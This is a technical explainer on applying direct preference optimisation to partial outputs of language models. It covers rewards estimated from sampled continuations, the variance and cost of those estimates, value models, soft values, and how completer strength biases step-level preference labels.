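# Direct preference optimisation with rewards estimated from sampled continuations

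## Preference training and the scoring of partial outputs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of outputs, one of which is labelled as better. Pretraining first teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a vast body of text. The pretrained model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers then fine-tune it on smaller, selected datasets. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this later training into instruction tuning, where the model imitates sample answers; preference fine-tuning, where it learns from comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

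Comparisons are attractive because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The older way of using them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that already imitates good answers. Developers collect human choices between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to those choices. Then they repeatedly sample new answers, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model to favour those with high scores. The procedure is complex and often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model and the sampling loop and trained on the pairs directly. According to Lambert, Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 all used DPO or a variant of it. He also reports that reinforcement learning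 usually performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, but that DPO remains widely used because it is much simpler to run.

Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO for whole answers judged by people. Much of the later work applies it to pieces of an answer, such as one line of a calculation, and uses automatic scores instead of human judgments. A model finishes the answer several times from each piece, and a program counts how many of these completions succeed. The count is only an estimate of how good the piece is.

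### From a reward to a loss

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an output and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. RLHF and DPO pursue the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

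The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their distributions diverge, so beta controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and because an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

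This objective has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The quantity $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ is almost a probability distribution over outputs, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, repairs that. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the repaired distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

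$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities toward outputs with high reward. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) note in *Provably Robust DPO* that as beta goes to zero, all the probability moves to the output with the highest reward, and as beta goes to infinity, the policy stays at the reference.

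Knowing the formula does not help much by itself, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output and is far too expensive to compute. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of an output, $\log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is a rule that connects rewards to choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, makes the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ equal to $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give an even chance; a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, and the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ sits in both rewards, so subtraction removes it. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the rejected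 one, what survives is the log-ratio contrast:

$$h_\theta=\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences under the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)]$$

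If training starts from the reference model, $h_\theta$ is initially zero and each pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred output, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. It does not include rewards and depends on quality only through which output is labelled $y_w$, so it treats pairs with large and small differences in quality the same way.

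### Why one score per output is too coarse

If a ten-line solution has an error in line seven that makes its answer wrong, the whole solution becomes the rejected output when it is paired with a correct one. An output's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, and the label applies to the whole sum, so training pushes down the probability of the six correct lines as well as the faulty one. Similarly, when a preferred solution reaches the right answer by luck, training pushes up the probability of its faulty steps.

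This partly averages out over many examples, because sound steps appear more often in successful outputs than in failed ones. But that takes a great deal of sampling, which *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies as a key obstacle to training on reasoning tasks. Working out which steps were responsible for the result is the credit assignment problem, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists ignoring it as a weakness of DPO on whole outputs. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing step-level DPO with a baseline that uses the same prompts and rollout settings but chooses its pairs only by whether the final solution is correct.

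The same problem arises when an assistant questions a user before answering, which is the subject of *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026). A natural score for an exchange is how much of the needed information it covers, minus a penalty for length, but this score can be computed only at the end and doesn't distinguish good questions along the way from wasted ones.

Human annotators can mark every step, but this is expensive, and rollouts are a cheaper substitute. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, they took problems with known answers, cut a solution off after a given step, and had a model called the completer write the rest several times. The step's score was the share of these continuations that reached the known answer. A cruder version of the score gives a step a 1 if any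 continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise. They used this version to train their process reward model (a model that scores each step of an output) because it fitted standard training code. The completer, a 7-billion-parameter model called LLemma-7B, wrote eight continuations per step.

### Values, advantages and rollouts

The prefix $s$ is the prompt plus the output the model has written so far. A step $a$ is the next piece of output being compared, which may be a line of reasoning, an agent's action, a speech, a conversational turn or a single token. The completer $\mu$ continues from there to the end, where a final score $R$ is available. Each such continuation is called a rollout. The completer may be the policy, an earlier version of it, or another model.

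The value of a partial output is the expected final score when a given completer continues from it. With $V^{\mu}(s)$ for the value of the prefix and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ for the value once step $a$ follows it, the advantage of the step is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the step does better than what the completer would have written on average at that point. If the only possible scores are right (1) and wrong (0), a value is simply a probability of success. Nobody can observe it directly, so the Monte Carlo estimate, the average over $K$ rollouts, stands in for it:

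$$\hat{Q}_K(s,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k$$

Each of these quantities depends on the model that completes the response. A strong model may be able to continue successfully from a step where a weak one cannot. The estimate also applies to the step as a whole rather than to its individual tokens. *TPPO* (2026), which uses sampled continuations to track how value changes along a response, cautions that a rise or fall in value between two points does not mean that value rises or falls at every token between them.

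DPO can be applied to steps with little change. The prefix $s$ replaces the prompt, the step replaces the output, and the completer's value replaces the reward. The normalising term is now $Z(s)$, a sum over every possible next step from $s$. Two candidates that continue the same prefix share this term, so it cancels as before. The prefix's value $V^{\mu}(s)$ also cancels, so scoring a pair with values or with advantages gives the same result.

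If the two steps continued different prefixes, each would have its own normalising term, and the loss would contain the unknown difference between those terms. This happens with whole multi-turn conversations, because their prefixes differ after the first differing turn. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes this complication and a modified loss, DMPO, that addresses it.

There is some looseness in using the completer's value as the reward. Liu and colleagues state the result for a policy that can improve at every step: the best policy satisfies

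$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\big(Q^*_{\beta}(s,a)-V^*_{\beta}(s)\big)$$

The starred values assume that the best policy also writes the later steps, and they subtract the KL penalty for those steps. $V^*_{\beta}(s)$ depends only on the prefix, so it cancels between two steps from the same prefix, as $\beta\log Z(s)$ did. But rollouts from an ordinary completer measure the outcome when that completer writes the later steps, so they do not estimate the starred values.

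### Where people do this

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) grow a tree of possible next steps for mathematics problems and spend more of the search on promising branches. At each depth, they compare steps that share a parent, taking the one with the highest estimated value as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. The values combine the correctness of the final answer with the model's own confidence in the intermediate steps, so they are not pure success rates. After each round of DPO, the updated policy generates the next tree.

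For agents, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes a method named CSO, which locates critical steps in failed attempts, confirms better alternatives by continuing from them, and trains on the confirmed ones with DPO. Agent rollouts are slow. *ProAct* (2026), which averages rollouts to value game states, reports that a 4-billion-parameter model takes 3 to 6 seconds for a single reasoning step and action. It therefore uses a completer that plays at random, which finishes over 1,000 rollouts of the puzzle game 2048 in under 3 seconds. This shows that the completer can be very different from the model being trained.

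*CollabLLM* (2025) scores a response in a conversation by simulating the turns that might follow it, so each rollout has to include simulated user replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) scores a debate speech by estimating a judge model's final confidence in the speaker's side.

Some methods build step-level preference pairs by having a stronger language model pick the better step instead of using rollouts. The model's choices introduce different errors from those of rollouts.

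### Two steps and eight rollouts

Suppose a model has written the opening lines of a solution to a mathematics problem, and A and B are two candidate next steps. The completer reaches the right answer with probability 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, but the people running the training don't know these probabilities. To estimate them, the completer writes K = 8 rollouts from each step, the same number that Wang and colleagues used, and a program marks each rollout right or wrong.

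Applied to the true values, the formula for the optimum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by $\exp(0.1/\beta)$. At a beta of 0.1 this factor is about 2.7, so if the reference model wrote the two steps equally often, the trained policy should favour A by roughly 73 to 27.

The rollouts give rougher values. The average of eight right-or-wrong marks is always a multiple of one eighth, so A's estimate cannot equal 0.6. It might be 0.625, 0.5 or something further off. The cruder any-success score would be useless here, because the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is above 99% from either step. If four of A's rollouts succeed and five of B's do, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.625, and the pair enters the training data as "B over A". This is a flip, a pair in which the step with the lower true value is labelled as preferred.

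Error can enter or grow at four stages: estimating the reward, building the pair, applying the loss and repeating the training. The estimate can be wrong because eight rollouts are a small sample, or because the completer's success rate is the wrong thing to measure. The pair usually records only which step scored higher, so 5 successes against 4 and 8 against 0 both become "B over A". The loss then treats these labels as if they followed the Bradley-Terry model, under which steps A and B with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 would yield "A over B" only 52.5% of the time. Comparisons between averages of eight rollouts follow a different rule. Further passes over the same pairs push the policy further toward whatever the labels favour, even where a label has the order wrong. In new rounds of training, as in the work of Xie and colleagues, a policy that has already learned from mistaken pairs generates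 the candidates for the next ones.

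## How many continuations an estimate needs

A Monte Carlo estimate requires the completer to continue the same partial output K times, sampling afresh each time. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) point out in *VinePPO* that text makes this unusually easy. A language model can resume from any point once it has read the preceding text, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning.

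The average of the K scores is an unbiased estimate of the completer's own value. Each rollout is a random draw from the endings the completer would write, so each score $R_k$ has expectation $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ by definition, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}_K(s,a)\big]=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[R_k]=Q^{\mu}(s,a)$$

This holds whether K is 1 or 1,000. But it holds only for the completer as it is run, with its sampling temperature and any length limit that cuts rollouts short. That completer's value may be the wrong thing to measure.

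A larger K reduces the spread of the estimate. If a single rollout's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the rollouts are independent, the average has variance $\sigma^2/K$. For right-or-wrong scores with success probability $p$, this is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}_K)=\frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the completer always succeeds or always fails. A graded score between 0 and 1 with the same mean can't have a larger variance, because squaring such a score never increases it. It can have a much smaller one. If a judge's confidence averages 0.6 and always lies between 0.4 and 0.8, its variance is at most 0.04, against 0.24 for a right-or-wrong score with the same mean. That is only a gain if the gap between good and bad steps doesn't shrink along with the noise.

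Since $p$ is unknown, the observed success rate usually takes its place in the formula. This is unreliable when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. A step with a true value of 0.7 gets eight successes out of eight about 6% of the time, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero.

### Comparing two steps

A preference pair depends on the difference between two estimates. Its variance is

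$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}_A-\hat{Q}_B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Q}_A,\hat{Q}_B)$$

With separate rollouts for each step the covariance is zero and the two variances simply add.

Steps A and B from the earlier example have true values of 0.6 and 0.5. With eight rollouts each, A's estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.24/8}\approx0.173$ and B's has $\sqrt{0.25/8}\approx0.177$. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.49/8}\approx0.25$, two and a half times the gap of 0.1 that the rollouts are supposed to detect.

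A modest standard of reliability is a standard error below half the true gap, so that the gap lies two standard errors from zero. For a gap of $\Delta$ this requires

$$K>\frac{4\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

For A and B the right-hand side is 196, so each step needs 197 rollouts. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

| True values | Gap | Standard error of the difference at K = 8 | Smallest K that meets the standard |
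|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 11 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 49 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 71 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 197 |
| 0.55 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 797 |

Eight rollouts are therefore nearly enough to recognise a blunder, but far too few to detect a slight improvement. Slight differences are probably common. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated how much each step changed the chance of a correct answer on competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all.

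### Why measured errors look smaller

Published measurements can make eight rollouts look much better than this. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) score a solution to a research-level mathematics problem by putting it in a model's prompt and counting how often the model then solves a related question. Their rollouts are attempts at that question, not continuations of a partial output, but they are averaged in the same way. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from a reference set of 64 rollouts and measured the mean absolute difference from the 64-rollout average. With eight or more rollouts, the difference was below 0.05 for all four models they tested.

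The binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.177 at $p=0.5$ and $K=8$. Part of the discrepancy arises because a mean absolute error is smaller than a standard error, and here it is 0.137. The reference also includes the rollouts being tested, so the two share some of their errors. If the samples were drawn without replacement, this overlap lowers the expected difference by about 6%, to 0.13. Some problems had two related questions, and if each had its own eight rollouts, averaging over both would lower the figure to roughly 0.09.

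That is still nearly twice the measured error. The most likely explanation for the remaining difference is that most success rates were far from 0.5. If a third of the solutions had a success rate of 0.5 and the others always succeeded or always failed, the mean error would be about 0.04 even without the second question. Son and colleagues note that a model solves an easy related question and fails a very hard one whatever solution it sees.

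Reasoning steps seem to follow the same pattern. Kazemnejad and colleagues treated the average of 256 rollouts as a step's true value and counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that. With their default of nine rollouts per estimate, 70% to 90% of estimates were correct. The possible averages of nine right-or-wrong scores are 0.11 apart, so at most one of them can fall within 0.05 of any true value. For true values in the middle of the range, that average comes up at most about a quarter of the time, so accuracy of 70% or more is possible only if most steps have values close to 0 or 1.

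The average error over a dataset can therefore be small even when the errors on undecided steps are large. At K = 8, a step with a true value of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.137, no matter how many easy cases the dataset contains.

### What the rollouts cost

Suppose a solution has $T$ steps of $\ell$ tokens each, and the program scores $m$ candidates at every step. A rollout that starts after step $t$ has to write the remaining $T-t$ steps, so the total number of generated tokens is

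$$K\,m\,\ell\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t)=K\,m\,\ell\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

For ten steps of 100 tokens, two candidates per step and K = 8, this comes to 72,000 tokens, or 72 times the length of the solution. At K = 197 it is about 1.8 million. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model generates up to 5,000 tokens per second on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, one problem takes 14 seconds with eight continuations and six minutes with 197, while 10,000 problems take 40 hours with eight and 41 days with 197. The number of tokens grows with the square of the number of steps.

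One way to limit the number of rollouts is to score fewer steps. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* works with solutions of up to 8,192 tokens and scores only four steps per problem. Each scored step has two candidates with eight rollouts each, so about 3,000 problems still require about 192,000 rollouts per training round.

Another option is to divide the rollouts unevenly. Within a pair this gains almost nothing, because the best split is proportional to the standard deviations of single rollouts, which are 0.49 for A and 0.50 for B. There is more to gain between pairs. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small pilot batch for each prompt and uses the remaining rollouts only on prompts whose pilot success rate is between 0.125 and 0.75. With 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, GRPO, a reinforcement learning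 method that gives every prompt the same number of answers, needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. With only 16, half of which went to the pilot, GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many.

They wanted to find prompts that give a strong training signal, and did not allocate rollouts between steps. But their idea is easily adapted to do so. For example, sampling could stop after eight rollouts if the score is 8 to 0 and continue if it is 5 to 4. The estimate would then no longer be exactly unbiased, because stopping when the gap looks wide keeps gaps that are wide by chance, while the others can still shrink with more rollouts.

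### Sharing rollouts in a tree

In a search tree, like the one Xie and colleagues use to build their preference pairs, a rollout from deep in the tree counts towards the estimate for every step on the path above it, so one finished solution can update ten estimates. But the estimates are then correlated, and rollouts that share text after the step being scored give less information about that step than the same number of independent rollouts.

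Suppose that after step A the completer writes one of two next steps with equal probability. One leads to success 90% of the time and the other 30%, which averages to A's value of 0.6. A single rollout's variance of 0.24 then splits into two parts, 0.09 from the choice of next step and 0.15 from everything later. Eight independent rollouts give a variance of $0.24/8=0.030$. If the tree instead samples two next steps and runs four rollouts from each, the variance is

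$$\frac{0.09}{2}+\frac{0.15}{8}\approx0.064$$

The standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.25, so the eight rollouts give a less precise estimate than four independent ones would. The loss of precision is small if the next step has little effect on the outcome and severe if it decides the outcome.

Estimates at different depths of the same tree have correlated errors because they share rollouts. If half of a prefix's rollouts pass through a later step A, the covariance between the prefix's estimate and A's estimate is half the variance of A's estimate. One lucky rollout raises the score of every step on its path, so several preference pairs from the same tree can contain the same error, and counting them as independent examples overstates the evidence.

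Sibling steps don't share rollouts, so their estimates are independent if the number of visits to each step is fixed. But most tree searches return more often to branches that have done well, which makes the visit counts depend on early luck. It also shifts a step's average towards what a selective search would achieve from that step, and away from what the completer would achieve without search.

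### Stopping early with a value model

A value model is a network that predicts the value of a partial output directly. With a value model, the completer can stop after one more step, and the program averages its predictions instead of final scores. In the ten-step example, this cuts the generated text from 72,000 tokens to 14,400.

Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, prove that stopping early cannot increase the variance, under certain assumptions. Write $s'$ for the partial output after one more step. The variance of a complete rollout's score is

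$$\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)=\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\mid s\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s')\mid s\big]$$

The last term is the variance from everything after the next step. Stopping the rollout at $s'$ removes this term, and since a variance is never negative, the resulting estimate is at least as precise. For step A, which has two possible continuations, stopping early would reduce the variance with eight samples from 0.030 to $0.09/8\approx0.011$.

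The argument compares two learned models, one that predicts values at $s'$ and one that scores finished outputs. Zhoubian and colleagues assume that both are unbiased and that their errors have equal variance and don't depend on the text being scored, so the errors cancel in the comparison. This is a reasonable simplification for their setting, a search at test time when nobody knows the right answer. When building training pairs, however, a program usually checks the final answer with little or no error, so the value model's error affects only early stopping. Zhoubian and colleagues treat this error as a single term that averaging over samples doesn't reduce. On that assumption, early stopping improves the estimate for step A only if the value model's typical error is below about 0.14, and the threshold falls as K rises.

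There is good evidence that value models miss the differences that matter for preference pairs. Kazemnejad and colleagues studied PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a value network alongside the policy, and replaced that network with Monte Carlo estimates. The network looked well trained on the standard check, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and used the network to identify the best one, its accuracy was little better than chance for most of training. Monte Carlo estimates were far more reliable. The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the Monte Carlo errors shrank because less of the outcome was still undecided.

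A network can pass the first test and fail the second if it learns only which problems are easy. That knowledge explains much of the variance in outcomes but doesn't help it choose between two steps on the same problem. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this pattern in a newer 4-billion-parameter model. Within a response, Monte Carlo values often jumped from one step to the next while the network's predictions barely changed. Sampling noise must account for some of those jumps, but it doesn't explain why the network also became less accurate on larger grids in a simple maze game, where its predictions could be compared with the true values.

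They trace part of the problem to the training target. The network learns from one final score $R$, repeated at every token, and its total squared error over a response of $T$ tokens with predictions $v_t$ and mean prediction $\bar{v}$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R-v_t)^2=T\,(R-\bar{v})^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar{v}-v_t)^2$$

The last term penalises any variation within the response. The true values would still minimise the expected loss with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, so the difficulty is in training. Neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, which adds to the flattening. When Li and colleagues trained the network on three well-separated positions per response, its error against Monte Carlo values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the response.

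In the PPO experiments, Monte Carlo estimates made each training iteration up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took, and the larger model in about two thirds. Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared K = 1, 3 and 9 continuations per estimate for the smaller model. Accuracy rose with K, but even small values worked well.

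That last result doesn't apply to DPO. Their method uses the estimates as plain multipliers in the policy's update, so the expected update is correct for any K and random errors tend to cancel over many updates. A hard preference label keeps only the sign of the difference between two estimates, and that sign can be wrong more often for some pairs than for others.

### Using a smaller completer

Rollouts also become cheaper if a smaller model writes them. The result is then an estimate of the smaller model's value, unless importance weights correct it. If $\nu$ is the small completer and $\mu$ the intended one, each rollout $\tau$ counts in proportion to how much more likely $\mu$ was to write it:

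$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\nu}\!\left[\frac{\mu(\tau\mid s,a)}{\nu(\tau\mid s,a)}\,R\right]$$

Weighting the rollouts removes the bias as long as the small model can generate any text the larger one can. But each weight is a product over all the tokens in the rollout, so small differences between the models compound, and a few rollouts can dominate the average. If the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed with variance $v$, K weighted rollouts are worth roughly $Ke^{-v}$ ordinary ones. For example, when the variance is 2, eight weighted rollouts are worth about one ordinary rollout.

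*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* avoids extreme weights by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter completer on the same solutions as the larger models it replaces, which have up to 8 billion parameters. The weights also depend on a learned critic. The method needs only the order of two candidates, so it tolerates errors that affect both equally. It keeps a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimated success rates differ by more than 0.4, which means one rate must be at least about 1.5 times the other. With eight equally weighted rollouts, this excludes 5 successes against 4 but admits 3 against 2, so at low success rates a difference of one success can still be enough to keep a pair.

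The evidence for the small completer is encouraging but indirect. In one test, a 1.5-billion and an 8-billion model were about equally accurate at predicting whether a partial solution could still lead to a correct answer. But the test counted a partial solution as promising if even one rollout succeeded, and meeting that standard is much easier than ranking two promising steps. A more relevant test took 100 selected pairs for each K and checked their order against 16 rollouts from the larger model. Agreement was high enough to justify using K = 8, and models trained at that setting were about as accurate as those trained with more rollouts. However, estimates from 16 rollouts are noisy. For two steps with values near 0.5, the difference between such estimates has a standard error of about 0.18, so the reference order may be wrong when the two disagree. On AIME 2024 and GPQA, the hardest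 mathematics and science benchmarks in the study, the small model lagged too far behind, so the larger models had to generate their own rollouts.

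## Errors that more continuations do not remove

Increasing K makes the estimate of the completer's value more precise, but it does not remove bias. That value may differ from the quantity in the formula for the optimal policy, the completer may be a poor stand-in for the policy, or the program that scores the endings may make mistakes.

Suppose step A's target value exceeds step B's by $\Delta$, and the estimates of these values have biases $b_A$ and $b_B$. As the number of continuations K grows, the estimated gap converges to $\Delta+b_A-b_B$. A bias that raises both estimates equally cancels. If $b_B$ exceeds $b_A$ by more than $\Delta$, the preference is flipped for large K, and sampling more continuations will not correct it.

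### The soft value

The exact optimum of the multi-step problem depends on the starred values $Q^*_\beta(s,a)$, in which the best policy also writes the later steps. Estimating them might seem to require rollouts from a policy that nobody has yet. However, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a formula that needs only the reference model:

$$Q^*_\beta(s,a)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)\;\big|\;s,a\big]$$

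The right-hand side is the step's soft value, and the average is over complete rollouts $\tau$. The derivation works backwards from the end of the output, where the value is the final score. One step earlier, the highest value a policy can achieve after the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the reference model's average of $\exp(\text{value}/\beta)$. The same formula then applies to this value one step earlier still, where the exponential cancels the logarithm. Repeating this back to step $a$ leaves a single average over complete rollouts.

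For right-or-wrong scores, a step from which the reference model succeeds with probability $p$ has the soft value

$$\beta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) applies the same formula to whole prompts and estimates its value by sampling answers from the reference model.

At a beta of 0.1, success rates of 0.6 for step A and 0.5 for step B become soft values of about 0.95 and 0.93, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.02. The gap is small because the best policy can also choose its later steps well, so it almost always succeeds from either step. It loses only the penalty for steering away from failures, which is about 0.05 from A and 0.07 from B.

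When beta is this small, the optimum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by roughly the ratio of their success rates, here 1.2. In the earlier example, the plain averages gave odds of 73 to 27 for A over B, but the optimal odds are only 55 to 45. The shortfall from the optimum equals beta times the KL divergence of the policy from the optimal policy. Overshooting at one step produces a small shortfall, about 0.007 if all later steps are optimal, but the policy can overshoot at every step, and the shortfalls add up.

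Plain averages overstate differences between promising steps but understate differences between unpromising ones. For example, with success rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the plain gap is 0.01 and the soft gap is 0.07.

The difference between the plain average and the soft value matters less for hard labels, which record only the order. With right-or-wrong scores, the soft value always rises with $p$, so both measures rank two steps the same way. With graded scores, such as a debate judge's confidence, they can rank steps differently. Suppose one step always scores 0.6 and another scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The plain averages are 0.6 and 0.5, but the soft values are 0.6 and 0.93, because a policy can learn to write the endings that score 1.

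If an estimated soft value replaces the average, then at a beta of 0.1 the result depends mostly on whether any rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, no successes gives an estimate of 0, one success gives 0.79 and eight give 1. The logarithm also biases the estimate downward. For step B, the estimate averages 0.92 instead of 0.93, an error of more than half the soft gap between A and B, though this bias shrinks as K grows.

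As beta rises, the soft value approaches the plain average. As beta falls to zero, it approaches the value of the best possible continuation with no penalty. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the difference between the soft value and this best value by $\beta H\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $H$ is the largest number of steps left and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that the reference model gives to any available step.

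### Why the reference model's values give one round of improvement

The single average over rollouts is exact only if the policy writes all of the text. In agent tasks and conversations, a server or a user writes part of it, and training the policy can't change what they do. The derivation in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* therefore changes only the probabilities of the model's own actions and takes a plain average over the environment's responses.

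Using plain averages instead of soft values can reverse the order of two steps even with right-or-wrong scores. Suppose an agent chooses between actions C and D. After C, it must type a command. The right command always leads to success, and the reference model types it 20% of the time. After D, success depends on a server that grants the request at random half the time. The plain averages are 0.2 for C and 0.5 for D, but at a beta of 0.1 the soft values are 0.84 and 0.5. With enough rollouts from the reference model, D will be labelled as preferred, although the optimal policy favours C.

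Liu and colleagues prove that fitting a policy's log-ratios to the reference model's advantages still produces a better policy than the reference model, unless the reference model is already optimal. The rollouts correctly measure the benefit of changing one step while the reference model writes the rest, and the proof shows that these gains add up when the policy changes every step. But the rollouts don't measure what the policy could gain from an early step by also improving the later ones. In the example, a round of training that included the prefix after C would train the policy to type the right command. New rollouts would then give C a value near 1, and the next round would train the policy to prefer C.

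The proof assumes exact advantages, training data that covers every possible step, and a squared-error loss. DPO on pairs built from eight rollouts meets none of these conditions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, but the reason for repeating the measurement still does.

### Completers that are too weak or too strong

Most of the evidence on completers comes from research on process reward models, where the target is whether a step is correct. Unlike a completer's value, correctness doesn't depend on which model continues the solution. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) gives conditions under which value and correctness agree. It assumes an ideal policy, which usually follows a correct step with another correct one and finds the right answer more easily from a correct step than from a wrong one. Under these assumptions, values rise along a run of correct steps,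 fall along a run of wrong ones, and differ widely between correct and wrong steps.

A real completer can fall short of this ideal by being too weak or too strong. A weak one fails whether the step it continues from is correct or incorrect, while a strong one may correct a mistake and still succeed.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *SCAN*, using ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first error, if there was one. Four completers, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each wrote eight rollouts from every step, and the first step from which no rollout succeeded counted as the predicted error. An error predicted too early means the completer underestimated a correct step, and one predicted too late means it overestimated a wrong step. Each completer also attempted every question 16 times from scratch, to measure how hard the question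 was for it.

Underestimates clustered on questions that the completer rarely solved. Overestimates from the stronger Qwen completers clustered on questions they usually solved, where they could repair mistakes. Overestimates from the Llama completers were spread more evenly. The proportion of noisy labels was 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers conclude that a completer has to suit the difficulty of the question, since completers that always succeed or always fail are equally uninformative.

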